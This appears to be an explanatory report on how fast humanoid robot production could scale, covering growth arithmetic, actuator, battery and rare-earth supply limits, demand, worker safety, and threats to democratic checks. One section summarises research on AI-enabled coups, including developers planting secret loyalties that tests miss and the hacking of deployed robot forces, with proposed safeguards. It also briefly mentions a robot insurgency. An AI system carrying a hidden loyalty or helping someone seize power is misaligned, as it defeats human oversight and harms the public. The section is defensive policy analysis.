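IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where robots from the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001. This has not led to explosive growth in robot production, presumably because assembly is only one step in expanding it. Somebody still has to supply the parts, build the next factory and find customers.

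The machines that automate the other steps may not look like people. *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will transform manufacturing, but rejects the idea of "hordes of robots building more robots". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* argues for industrial robots rather than humanoids. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. Those jobs would still need people, but perhaps far fewer, so counting only humanoids could miss much of the change.

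### How fast the numbers could grow

Small differences in the growth rate make a large difference to the date. The forecast for 2026 mentioned earlier was 62,500 humanoids. Reaching 100 million a year would take a 1,600-fold increase. If output multiplies by g each year, the time needed is

t = ln(1,600) / ln(g)

| Growth in yearly output | Time to 100 million a year | First full year above that level |
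|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2 years | 2045 |
| 86% | 11.9 years | 2038 |
| Doubling | 10.6 years | 2037 |
| Quadrupling | 5.3 years | 2032 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 86% rate is roughly the growth needed to go from 62,500 robots in 2026 to the 750,000 a year that IDC expects by 2030. Shipments roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but from a very small base. Lee doesn't think a working prototype with human abilities exists yet, and expects that once one does, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more affordable robots.

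Actuator supply is one of several things that could slow the growth. The Unitree G1 has 29 motorised joints, so building 100 million similar robots a year would take 2.9 billion actuators. Schaeffler has a deal to supply at least a million, which is large by present standards, but a million actuators would equip only about 34,000 of these robots. Makers of motors, gears and bearings would have to expand along with the robot factories.

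The total supply of batteries looks less restrictive. If each robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 100 million would need 200 gigawatt-hours, about as much as three million electric cars with 65-kilowatt-hour batteries. The larger problem is how long a robot can work between charges, because a job that needs two robots to cover one shift also needs twice as many of every other part.

Compact electric motors usually contain magnets made with rare-earth metals. Even at one kilogram of magnets per robot, building 100 million robots a year would take 100,000 tonnes of magnets, probably a large share of what the world makes today. New mines and refineries take years to open, so a shortage could last a long time even if people predicted it.

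Demand may matter more than any of these. The laboratories, schools and exhibitions that buy most humanoids today won't need 100 million a year. Lee gives the example of Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still aren't widespread. Demand could rise quickly, though, if better software made existing hardware useful, and Cotra and Lee agree that a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids would be evidence for the shorter timelines.

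### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

Capable robots could also help a person seize power, even if the robots did exactly what they were told. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Troops ordered to fire on a parliament might refuse. If robots replaced the troops, a few people might be able to carry out a coup without anyone else's agreement. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

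Forethought describes several ways to gain control of such a force. A head of state might insist that military robots put his or her orders above the law. A developer might give the robots a secret loyalty that tests don't detect, or an attacker might hack them after the army deploys them. Someone with a large lead in AI might secretly build a new force.

Workers have a similar power because they can stop a government or company from functioning by going on strike. If robots could do the strikers' jobs, strikes would lose much of their force. Perlo and colleagues expect employers to depend less on workers and become less responsive to their needs. Alt and colleagues add that robot fleets require factories, supply chains and repair services, which favours a few very large owners. They also warn that the change could be hard to reverse once people have lost practical skills and rebuilt their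 workplaces around machines, much as cities struggle to undo decades of building for cars.

The argument about coups assumes AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges. It doesn't depend on humanoids, since armed drones and vehicles could replace many soldiers sooner. Robot armies would still need mechanics, fuel and spare parts for some time, so the power to refuse might pass from soldiers to the people who maintain the machines before it disappeared. There would be fewer of these people than the soldiers the machines replaced, and they might be easier to bribe or threaten.

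Forethought recommends setting rules and technical limits before armies deploy such systems widely. It says governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, have outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also says military robots should refuse illegal orders, but commanders may not trust a robot to judge what is legal, and the robot could refuse legal orders too.

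### Taking people out of dangerous work

Robots could also make people safer. Alt and colleagues hope robots will take over dangerous and repetitive jobs and give elderly and disabled people more independence. Perlo and colleagues point to farm and factory jobs that may go unfilled as working-age populations shrink. Vermeer and colleagues warn about a robot insurgency but think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

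Robots would improve safety most clearly where the work itself is dangerous. A person who no longer has to enter a burning building can't be hurt in it, even if the robot fails. But none of these sources includes an estimate of how many injuries general-purpose robots would prevent, and most of the humanoids now in real jobs carry boxes or load parts. Replacing people in those jobs might prevent strained backs more often than deaths. It would also expose other workers to the robots, especially those who clear jams and make repairs. Employers could check whether injuries fall overall by comparing injuries per million parts handled before and after they introduce the robots, including injuries to the people who maintain them.
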